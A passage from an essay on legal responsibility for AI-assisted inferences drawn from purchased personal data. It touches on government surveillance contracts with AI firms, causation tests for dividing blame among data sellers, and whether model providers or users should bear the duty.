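The department had a reasonable point about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But its assurance didn't answer Amodei's argument. If agencies may buy the data without a warrant, as the Defense Intelligence Agency believed, compiling it may also be a lawful purpose, regardless of what it is called.

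The talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and soon amended it to exclude deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. Such a clause restricts use, but weakly, because the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and the company may be unable to see what a classified system is doing. A bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but did not become law, would have applied at an earlier stage by stopping agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

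### When every part is innocent

Suppose a calendar company, an address-book company and a search company each lawfully sell the employer one clue about the same employee. The employer then asks someone else's model what the clues mean. In the earlier arithmetic, no single clue raised the chance that the employee was job-hunting above 9%, but all three together raised it to 55%.

A court might ask whether any one company's data was enough to make the conclusion likely. None was, so none of the three companies would be responsible. Or the court might ask, as courts often do about accidents, whether the conclusion would have been likely without that company's data. Removing any one clue lowers the chance to 29% or less, so all three would be responsible, even though each sold a fact that was harmless to nearly everybody else. Because the two tests give opposite results, causation can't settle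 how to divide the blame.

The bulk-data rule instead covers people who knew, or reasonably should have known, what they were doing. A bank that processes the payment for an illegal sale does not break the rule, and neither does the owner of an undersea cable that carries the data. But in one of the official examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells access to its foreign parent. The company breaks the rule if it should have known that the chatbot could be made to reproduce the data.

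That example only partly answers the question, because it concerns data the chatbot had absorbed rather than a conclusion it had worked out from other people's records. *Google Spain* is a closer case, because Google had duties even though every page it linked to was lawful. A model that searches for records, connects them and writes up the result does more of the connecting than Google did, and it is hard to see why its provider should have a cable owner's immunity.

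The provider's duty would be more workable if it covered only what its system could recognise within a single task, such as an instruction to find out which employees are planning to leave. Holding the provider responsible for everything a user might eventually work out would require it to keep a long-term record of everyone's questions, which is itself a threat to privacy. The companies that sold the data should be responsible if the buyer's request revealed what it was for, as with the list of devices from the restaurant.

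Most of the duty would then fall on the user, who chose the target and decided what to do with the answer. An employer is practical to sue because it has an address and records that a court can demand. It is much harder to find a stranger who uses an openly available model to act on a grudge, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.
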